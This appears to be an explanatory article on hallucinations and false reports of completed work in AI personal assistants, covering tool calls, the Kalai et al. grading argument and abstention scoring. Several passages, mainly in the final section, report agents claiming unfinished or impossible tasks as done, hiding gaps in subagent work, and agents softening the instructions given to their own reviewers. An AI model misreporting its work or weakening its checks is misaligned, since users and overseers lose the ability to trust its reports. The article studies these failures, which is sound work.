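# Invented facts and false reports of completed work in AI personal assistants

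## How an AI assistant carries out a request and reports back

An AI personal assistant, which makers often call an agent, is a large language model connected to software and devices it can operate, such as a mail program, a calendar, a music service, lamps and speakers. People make requests in ordinary language, and it answers the same way, usually with a short report of what it did. Sometimes the answer contains something false or describes a job as done when it is not. Both errors can read as fluently as a correct report, so the wording is little help in spotting them.

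### From text to action

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Other software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. For an input x and a reply of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

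P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

That formula has no separate term for the state of a calendar or a loudspeaker, so the model can write reliably about either one only if the facts are in x. Training gives the model a great deal of general knowledge, but no information about what happened in a user's kitchen a minute ago.

The harness, the software around the model, puts those facts into x. At the start of a run, it assembles the maker's instructions, the user's request, often some notes from earlier conversations, and a description of each available tool. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365* page, for instance, lists tools such as `outlook_email_search` and `outlook_calendar_search`. The model doesn't run these tools itself but requests them with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, such as `search_calendar(text="dentist", from="2026-12-07")`. The harness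 recognizes the format, passes the request to the calendar software, and adds the answer to the end of the text. The model then continues, perhaps with another tool call. When it writes prose without a call, the harness shows that prose to the user as the report. The full record of messages, calls and results is called the run's trajectory.

Some tools can do much more than search a calendar. ChatGPT can operate desktop programs, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives starting a Spotify playlist as an example. In that case, the calls are clicks and keystrokes, and the tool returns a view of the screen.

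The model and the harness can come from different developers. OpenClaw, a free agent that users install on their own machines, has no model of its own. The reporter who tried it for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* chose Anthropic's Claude as the model but could have chosen ChatGPT. The harness let the model run commands, handle files and install software it lacked. When the reporter forwarded some voice memos, the agent downloaded a transcription program, installed it and saved the transcripts to his desktop.

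An assistant can do only what its tools allow. Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 could only search until July 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it gained tools that can send email and manage calendar events. An organization's administrator has to enable these tools first. The same model, given the same request, can therefore move a meeting on one account but only find it on another, where it could still falsely report that it had moved the meeting.

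### One request, eight tool calls

Suppose on Monday, 7 December 2026, a user says, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday, tell Dana, and play jazz in the kitchen." The assistant can use the user's calendar, contacts, messages and speakers, and the dental clinic's booking page. A run with no mistakes might go like this.

| Tool call | What comes back | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search the calendar for "dentist" | One event: Wednesday 9 December, 2:00 pm, Hill Street Dental, booking 4471 | Unchanged |
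| Look for free times at the clinic on Friday 11 December | 3:15 pm, 4:30 pm | Unchanged |
| Change booking 4471 to Friday, 3:15 pm | "Confirmed" | The clinic has Friday; the calendar still has Wednesday |
| Change the calendar event to Friday, 3:15 pm | "Updated" | Clinic and calendar agree |
| Look up "Dana" in contacts | One entry: Dana Ruiz, mobile number | Unchanged |
| Send Dana Ruiz the text "My dentist appointment is now Friday at 3:15 pm" | "Delivered" | The message is on Dana's phone |
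| List the speakers in the home | Kitchen speaker, kitchen display, living room speaker | Unchanged |
| Play jazz on the kitchen speaker | "Playing" | Jazz in the kitchen |

The assistant then reports, "Your dentist appointment is now Friday at 3:15 pm, Dana has the new time, and jazz is playing in the kitchen."

Here, "state" means what is true in the calendar, the account or the room after the assistant has acted, even if the assistant reports something different. Only four of the eight calls changed it. The appointment exists in two places, the clinic's books and the user's calendar, which is easy to forget when speaking the request. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* suggests the command "Add a dentist appointment to my calendar for next Monday at 2 PM." That command creates a calendar entry but doesn't contact the dentist.

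A harness can also have a guardrail, a check that can stop a call before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that names the app and the proposed action, with buttons to allow or deny it. On such a system, the user might see a card before the text to Dana goes out, and the run would wait until the user responds.

### Where errors enter

An assistant can misread the request itself. In "Move my dentist appointment to Friday", the word "Friday" is much less clear on a Thursday night than on a Monday. "Move" might mean changing only the calendar entry, if the user has already phoned the clinic. On a shared speaker, the assistant also has to work out who "my" refers to, since several people in the house may have a dentist. After a misreading, every later tool call can succeed, and the report will accurately describe a task the user didn't ask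 for.

The model also has to fill in each field of a tool call. If it skips the search for free times, it still needs a time for the new calendar entry, and 2:00 pm is a natural guess because the old appointment was at 2:00 pm. It could invent contact details in the same way. Anthropic's *Using Claude with iOS apps* notes that Claude has no direct access to an iPhone user's contacts, so any phone number for Dana would have to come from the user or from other material in the run. If it came from neither, it would be invented, but it would look just like a real one.

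The assistant may also pick the wrong tool, or use the right one on the wrong target. It can create a new event when it should have changed the old one, which leaves two dentist appointments in the week. If an address book has two Danas, it may choose the wrong one. If a kitchen has a speaker and a display, it may play the music on the one with its volume at zero.

The assistant also has to interpret the results it receives. If the clinic's page returns "Request received, we will call to confirm," the appointment is not yet confirmed, although the wording resembles a confirmation. A message service may return "queued" when the phone has no signal and the message has not been sent. An empty search result can mean that there is no appointment or that the search covered the wrong week.

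The assistant writes its report last. It generates the report as it does its other text, conditioned on the record of the run, rather than copying the details automatically from that record. The closing message can therefore wrongly give the time as 3:00 even when all eight calls succeed. A report can also be false because it comes too early. When a user asks Claude on an iPhone to text somebody, Claude prepares the message and shows a preview card, which the user taps to open Messages. If the assistant writes "I've told Dana" as the card appears, the claim is false at that point and remains false if the user never sends the message.

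Small error rates add up over a run. If each of the eight calls had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole run would be right about 85% of the time. But assuming independence is optimistic in one respect, because an early error tends to spread. A guessed time of 2:00 pm would go into the calendar, then to Dana, then into the report. Because all three would match, someone who checked the report against the calendar would find nothing wrong, and the mistake would show only in the clinic's books.

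### What to call the errors

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in the material it was given. If the report on the dentist run added that "Dr. Patel is looking forward to seeing you," that would be a hallucination even if the dentist happened to be called Patel, because no Dr. Patel appears in the results. Hallucinations can occur at any point in a run, including in a tool call or in the text to Dana, where the user may never see them.

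The other terms concern reports of work. In a *false success*, the assistant says the job is done, but the state shows it is not. For example, the clinic's page rejects the change, but the assistant reports "Your appointment is now Friday," and the user arrives on Friday to find no appointment. In an *overclaim*, the assistant reports work that its trajectory shows it did not do. Suppose the report on the clean run had ended "and I checked that nothing else clashes on Friday." That would be an overclaim even if the day were free, because none of the eight calls looked at the rest of Friday's calendar.

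False successes and overclaims often coincide. If the assistant reports that Dana has the new time but never sent the message, the report is both. A misleading tool result can cause a false success that isn't an overclaim. For example, a speaker with its volume at zero may well return "Playing," so the trajectory supports the report even though the kitchen is silent. Reading the trajectory is enough to catch an overclaim, but somebody has to go and listen to catch this kind of false success.

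An *omission* is harder to notice, because every word of the report can be true. The assistant leaves part of the work undone without saying so: "Your dentist appointment is now Friday at 3:15 pm, and jazz is playing in the kitchen." This report leaves out the request involving Dana. A user who remembers making three requests may catch it, but open-ended jobs often have no such count to check against. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes handing the sorting of his inbox to three assistants. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he was comfortable relying on them. He now jokes that an unanswered email is the agent's fault. If an agent leaves an important message out of his morning summary, he can't tell from the summary that it is missing.

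An *honest failure* is a run in which the assistant fails to complete the request and tells the user so: "The clinic has nothing free on Friday, so your appointment is still on Wednesday at 2:00 pm. I haven't messaged Dana. Jazz is playing in the kitchen." The assistant does less of the job here than in the omission, but the user is better off because they know exactly what remains. *Abstention* is when a model declines to answer or act because it is not sure enough. For example, the assistant could hold back the text and ask which Dana the user meant.

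### The assistants of late 2026

Several assistants are built into devices people already own. Apple's Siri AI arrived with iOS 27. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, sees advantages in its being part of the phone or computer, drawing on personal context about the user, and being able to fetch data from and act in both Apple's apps and other companies'. However, he rates its underlying models well behind the best available. Gemini for Home runs on Google's speakers and displays. Its free features cover home devices, music, timers, lists, reminders and calendar events, while searching home camera footage requires a paid plan. Amazon's Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa, offers similar features through Echo speakers.

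Other assistants run in the cloud and keep working after the user closes the app. One is Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026. Each user's Muse has its own virtual computer and browser, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it sending email, booking travel, filling in forms and negotiating on a person's behalf. It asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and users decide whether it may send mail or only read it. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* also lists calendars, payments, health and the smart home among the areas it can work with, and the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* names Gmail and Spotify among the services it can link to. Going by these descriptions, Muse could attempt all three parts of the dentist request.

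OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an everyday use in which a dot notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

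Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Duet, a separate app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. Anthropic opened it in October as a research preview, with a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Siegler uses Muse, dots and Duet side by side for email and finds Duet the most useful for keeping an overview of his inbox. He still rejects every reply the agents draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name.

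Google began rolling out a task mode for its Gemini assistant in November. According to Newsroom America (2026), the mode can phone businesses, analyze utility bills and make purchases under a spending cap. Unlike a calendar tool, it could in principle call the dental clinic.

OpenClaw is older than most of these, and Meta modeled Muse on it. It went viral in early 2026 and was briefly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. People use it from ordinary chat apps to send email, manage calendars and check in to flights. It has full access to the computer it runs on, and it interrupts the user only when it needs a password or payment details.

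## Why language models state false things that look right

All of these assistants run on language models, which can get facts wrong even when they use no tools. In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

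Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that learning from text first makes some false statements likely, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Errors that begin in training

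In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Some of that text is false, and the model may repeat it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can be expected to generate errors even if every statement in its training text is true.

Their proof links two tasks. One is generating statements. The other is a yes-or-no test they call "is it valid?", in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

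error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's output to which the model assigns probabilities above 1/|E|. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

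The factor of 2 arises in each of the two ways the rule can fail the test. First, the rule can accept a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Second, the rule can reject true statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 10% of the training text, and therefore 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its output also falls below the line. True statements can fill only a little of that 10%, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

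A question about a birthday has 364 false replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model fails the yes-or-no test on 10% of items and δ is 1%, at least 18% of its replies about birthdays will be false.

Models do worse on the yes-or-no test when the facts don't follow a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it gets enough labeled examples, but no number of examples would let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

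How well a model learns facts that follow no pattern depends on how often they appear in the training text. A birdwatcher who has seen many species exactly once in a new forest can expect to find more that she hasn't seen at all. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations so far that occurred only once. Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to facts. Many people's birthdays appear in print once, perhaps in an obituary, and the share of birthdays that appear only once indicates how many others the model never saw. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

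The "about" covers some correction terms. With N training examples and a once-seen share of sr, the full bound for birthdays is:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This lower bound holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified model where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. For 100 million examples and an sr of 20%, the bound is about 18% before subtracting δ. It is fairly tight, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above sr.

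*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns ran a series of simulations, varying the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicts. The theory is also consistent with how seldom models get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, since both appear many times in training data.

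Models also make errors about facts that appear more than once in their training data. Invented references are a notorious example, even though paper titles tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and gave the correct answer, 1.

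### How grading rewards a guess

The lower bound applies to a model right after pretraining. Developers then train it further, which reduces hallucinations, and in principle they could teach it to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage that answer.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so a model scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale, but its instructions could rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Because developers use such scores to choose training methods and compare versions, they can unintentionally select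 for guessing.

A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, two older OpenAI models had similar accuracy: o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first test because it guessed less.

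Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 75%, the expected score is zero.

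| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Target 50% (costs 1) | Target 75% (costs 3) | Target 90% (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams have long taken marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the marking rule, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious. They want the rule included in the popular tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of other tests reward guessing.

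In February 2026, researchers tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, this lowered all four scores. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would give a developer a reason to leave the method out. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

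### Would better grading be enough?

Stating a penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the rule on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the target at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The threshold still made little difference when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, which should have left them with only two numbers to compare.

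All but one of the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose, so Moon's result may not apply to the best assistants. Moon's result also doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models under such a rule for years. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model on answers that depended on the target, but the model didn't follow new targets consistently. I expect larger training efforts to do better, but there is little evidence for that yet.

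Another objection is that a model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates calibration from discrimination. A model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being no better than guessing. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, this figure was mostly between 70% and 85%.

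In a simulation, a model with a figure of 71% got a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a figure of 85%, it would still have to withhold about 28%. Few companies would sell an assistant that withheld half of its correct answers, so on this account models keep guessing partly because abstaining loses too many correct answers.

Yona and colleagues propose that a model that is unsure of an answer should give it with a hedge that matches its actual uncertainty. "I think the clinic opens at eight, but I'm not sure" keeps the information and warns the user. They would count only a confident error as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept that a choice between answering and abstaining is too crude, and they mention hedged answers as a desirable extension of their scoring. The two proposals are compatible, though neither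 helps when a model is confidently wrong. Unlike a model taking a quiz, an assistant can also look the fact up or ask the user, so the user loses much less when the assistant holds back an answer.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more sweeping objection to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It argues that a language model works with statistical patterns and has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks a basis, so rewarding abstention would only teach it another pattern of words. Others have offered mathematical proofs that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues answer with the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is far less useful than a chatbot. The example shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but leaves open whether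 a general-purpose model can avoid it without losing too much usefulness.

The theory also doesn't show how much each of its two causes contributes. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but their analysis doesn't measure them separately.

### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Research on the inside of a model partly counters the claim that it has no mechanism for detecting missing knowledge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time, and found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. A question about something the model knows activates other features (internal patterns that stand for a concept) that suppress the refusal, according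 to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented the finding to a general audience. In one of its figures, which Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude* reproduces, a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the "known answer" features, and Claude answers. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the refusal stays active.

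The mechanism can misfire when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Recognition switches off the refusal, and the model then produces the most likely continuation. It may therefore give false details about a well-known person while correctly declining to discuss an obscure one. The mechanism in this model tracked the model's own knowledge only roughly, because it responded to how familiar the name was rather than to whether the fact was available.

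Personal requests are full of familiar names. Suppose a user asks when she can check in at a hotel, and her booking email names a famous chain but gives no time. A model that recognizes the chain could answer "3:00 pm", the usual time at such hotels, without saying that the time isn't in the email. The circuit study dates from March 2025 and covered one small model, so it is unclear whether the assistants of late 2026 fail in this way.

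### When the answer is in the user's own data

A user's appointments normally don't appear in the training text at all, so the assistant has to look them up in the calendar or the mailbox.

Search removes much of the need to guess, and several studies have found that it reduces hallucinations. But the model still has to start the search. Yona and colleagues describe this as exchanging a storage problem for a control problem. The model no longer needs to store every fact, but it must determine when it lacks the facts it needs and how much weight to give a search result that conflicts with what it learned in training. If the search finds nothing useful, the incentive to guess returns, because under right-or-wrong grading a guess still scores better than "I couldn't find it."

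The typical error is then a detail that the retrieved text doesn't support. Imagine that the dental clinic writes: "We can offer Friday at 3:15 or 4:30. Please reply by Wednesday to hold a slot." Here are four ways an assistant could get that email wrong:

| Assistant's summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Your appointment is on Friday at 3:15." | An offer has become a booking |
| "The clinic can see you on Friday at 3:30." | The time is close to one in the email but doesn't appear there |
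| "Reply by Friday to hold a slot." | The day is in the email but belongs to something else |
| "Dr. Patel can see you on Friday at 3:15 or 4:30." | The name may come from another email or from nowhere |

Each summary is mostly right, and three of the four contain only details a clinic might well have sent. The wording of a summary reflects both the email and what the model learned in training about how such messages usually read. Emails from clinics very often confirm appointments, so a confirmation is a likely continuation even when this email only offers an appointment.

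In a well-known early case from December 2024, Apple's software condensed a group of BBC news alerts on iPhones into a false headline saying that the man charged with killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, but the headline appeared under its name, and readers could discover the error only by opening the alerts. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple paused the summaries for news apps.

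Later assistants had similar trouble with news. The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated across languages and regions, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Because the test dates from 2025 and the assistants usually had to find the articles as well as report on them, the figure is a poor estimate of how often a current assistant would distort a single email. But it shows that access to sources didn't make the answers dependable.

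### How often current models guess

The research firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The test's main score adds points for right answers, subtracts the same amount for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule works the same way when its target is 50%, except that they also state the penalty in the question.

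The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

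A rate of 59% means that when a model doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and declines the rest, not that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions and declines 16, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives one or two wrong answers, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. The second model is far more dependable for a user who can't check the answers, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

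A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate isn't always a sign of a good model. A buyer also needs to look at accuracy. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate in one of its 2026 rankings, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 67% of answers correct.

Models have improved since Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025. At that time, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-6 Astra led the ranking that included Fable 5.1, scoring 44 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Exact comparisons over time are risky because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 without the questions that had become too easy, which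 lowered most models' scores.

These questions test what a model has stored from training, so the rates don't predict how often an assistant will misstate a calendar entry it has just retrieved. The rates are more relevant when the lookup fails or never happens. The range from 4% to 59% among leading models also suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends heavily on its developers' choices, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

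### Why the errors are hard to see

Readers often judge an unfamiliar text by how well it is written, because bad spelling, clumsy grammar or a muddled explanation suggests that the writer may also have been careless with the facts. This is less reliable for text from a language model. Pretraining captures the patterns of spelling and grammar almost perfectly, but dates, names and amounts often follow no pattern. The mistakes are therefore concentrated in details that a reader can't check by looking at the sentence, such as whether an appointment is at 3:15 or 3:45.

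A false detail is also usually the kind of detail a reader would expect. Nature (2026) reports that Guillaume Cabanac, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, found a citation of his own work that he didn't recognize. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it named Nature as the journal, and its identifier didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected that an AI had invented the citation. Someone who knew his field less well would have had little reason to doubt it, because its details looked plausible.

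People who are unsure tend to hesitate or say "I think", but a model's wording often gives no such sign. Much of the text it learned from is written with authority. Further training can make it sound even more certain, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Training can also make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers.

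A false statement is harder to find among correct ones. Suppose a morning summary of a user's email contains 30 details, one of which is wrong. If she checks three at random, she has a 90% chance of missing the error. After a few weeks of such checks, she has good reason to think the summaries are accurate and may stop checking them, which will happen more often with a better assistant.

Repeating a question sometimes reveals the model's uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong. But most people ask once and see only one answer. Repetition also doesn't expose what Yona and colleagues call confident hallucinations, where the model would give the same wrong answer each time.

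## Why an assistant says a job is done when it is not

When a model gets a birthday wrong, the right date may not be in the text it was given. An assistant reporting on its own work usually has the information it needs, because it has a record of its actions and the tool results. It can still report a job as done when it isn't, sometimes because a tool returned a misleading result and sometimes because the report doesn't match the record.

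### When a tool's answer misleads

Many services reply to a request before they carry it out. Say the assistant calls `play_music("jazz", "kitchen speaker")` and the music service returns "accepted". The speaker has lost its Wi-Fi connection, so the request sits in a queue and nothing plays. The assistant reports, "Jazz is playing in the kitchen," because it took "accepted" to mean that the music had started, when it meant only that the request was in the queue. Similarly, a mail program can accept a message that the recipient's server rejects a minute later, when the assistant may have already finished running.

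An assistant sometimes gets no reply after it sends a request to other software. Amazon's *Troubleshooting Guide for Smart Home Add-ons*, written for companies that connect their devices to Alexa, explains that Alexa logs an error if a company's software takes more than eight seconds to respond. If many households have a routine set for 7 am, the software can receive more requests than it can handle, and its server then discards some of them. A timeout alone doesn't show whether the request took effect. If an assistant assumes that it did, it may say music is playing in the kitchen when none is. If it assumes the opposite and tries again, it could send the same text message twice.

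An error message can also be vague, missing or easy to misread. Amazon asks companies to return a specific code where they can, such as `ENDPOINT_UNREACHABLE` for a speaker that is switched off, so that Alexa can give the customer a relevant answer. Some tools return less specific messages. For example, the assistant might try to change booking 4471 and get back a page headed "Thank you for using Hill Street Dental", with "This time is no longer available" further down. If it mistakes the page for a confirmation, it will update the calendar, text Dana and report a Friday appointment that doesn't exist.

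Some agents carry on with a task even when the error is plain. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Its task was to download and summarize the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference, which don't exist. The file it saved contained only an error message with the words "Permission denied". The agent wrote a summary anyway and reported that the analysis was complete.

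### When the model never takes the action

An assistant can report that it made a change when it has only looked up information. For example, it finds a dentist appointment on Wednesday in the calendar, asks the clinic for free times on Friday and gets 3:15 pm. Then it writes, "I've moved your dentist appointment to Friday at 3:15 pm." Both tool calls worked, and every detail in the message comes from their results, but the assistant never moved the appointment.

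This slip is easy to make because a reply without a tool call usually ends the run. If the model writes "I'll move it to 3:15 now" but leaves out the call, nothing more happens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the company's newest models, lists "A turn ends before the work is done" among the behaviors developers may encounter.

In other cases the assistant has no tool for the request. For example, a user might ask an assistant to move a meeting and text Dana the new time, when the assistant can manage the calendar but can't send texts. It sends Dana nothing, yet its report ends, "Dana has the new time." A language model is likely to follow a polite request with a confirmation, whether or not it had any means of fulfilling the request. In early tests, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, often falsely claimed to have finished tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible,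 such as changing code that didn't exist, according to the company's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025).

### When information gets lost along the way

On larger jobs, the main assistant may hand parts of the work to subagents and receive a short report from each. A subagent assigned to the clinic might ask to move an appointment, get the answer "Request received, we will call to confirm," and report "Rebooked for Friday at 3:15." If the main assistant sees only that report, its message to the user will be false even though it matches everything in the assistant's own record.

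Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing how the company tested the model, acknowledges that it "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) quoted that line in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* and tested the effect of these helpers. They had six Claude and GPT models review sets of files in 1,200 runs, requiring helpers in half and forbidding them in the other half. Most of the models were more likely to open every file with helpers. But when a review with helpers was incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

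An agent that checks the work can be misled too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes reviewing agents that believed another agent's flattering write-up. This occasionally happened even after Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review.

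Instructions can also be lost during a long run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and many harnesses make room by replacing older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Suppose forms from the clinic's website fill the record, and the harness shortens the user's request to "User wants dentist appointment moved to Friday," leaving out the parts about Dana and the jazz. The assistant moves the appointment and truthfully reports that it did, but it doesn't mention the rest of the request because the model no longer has it.

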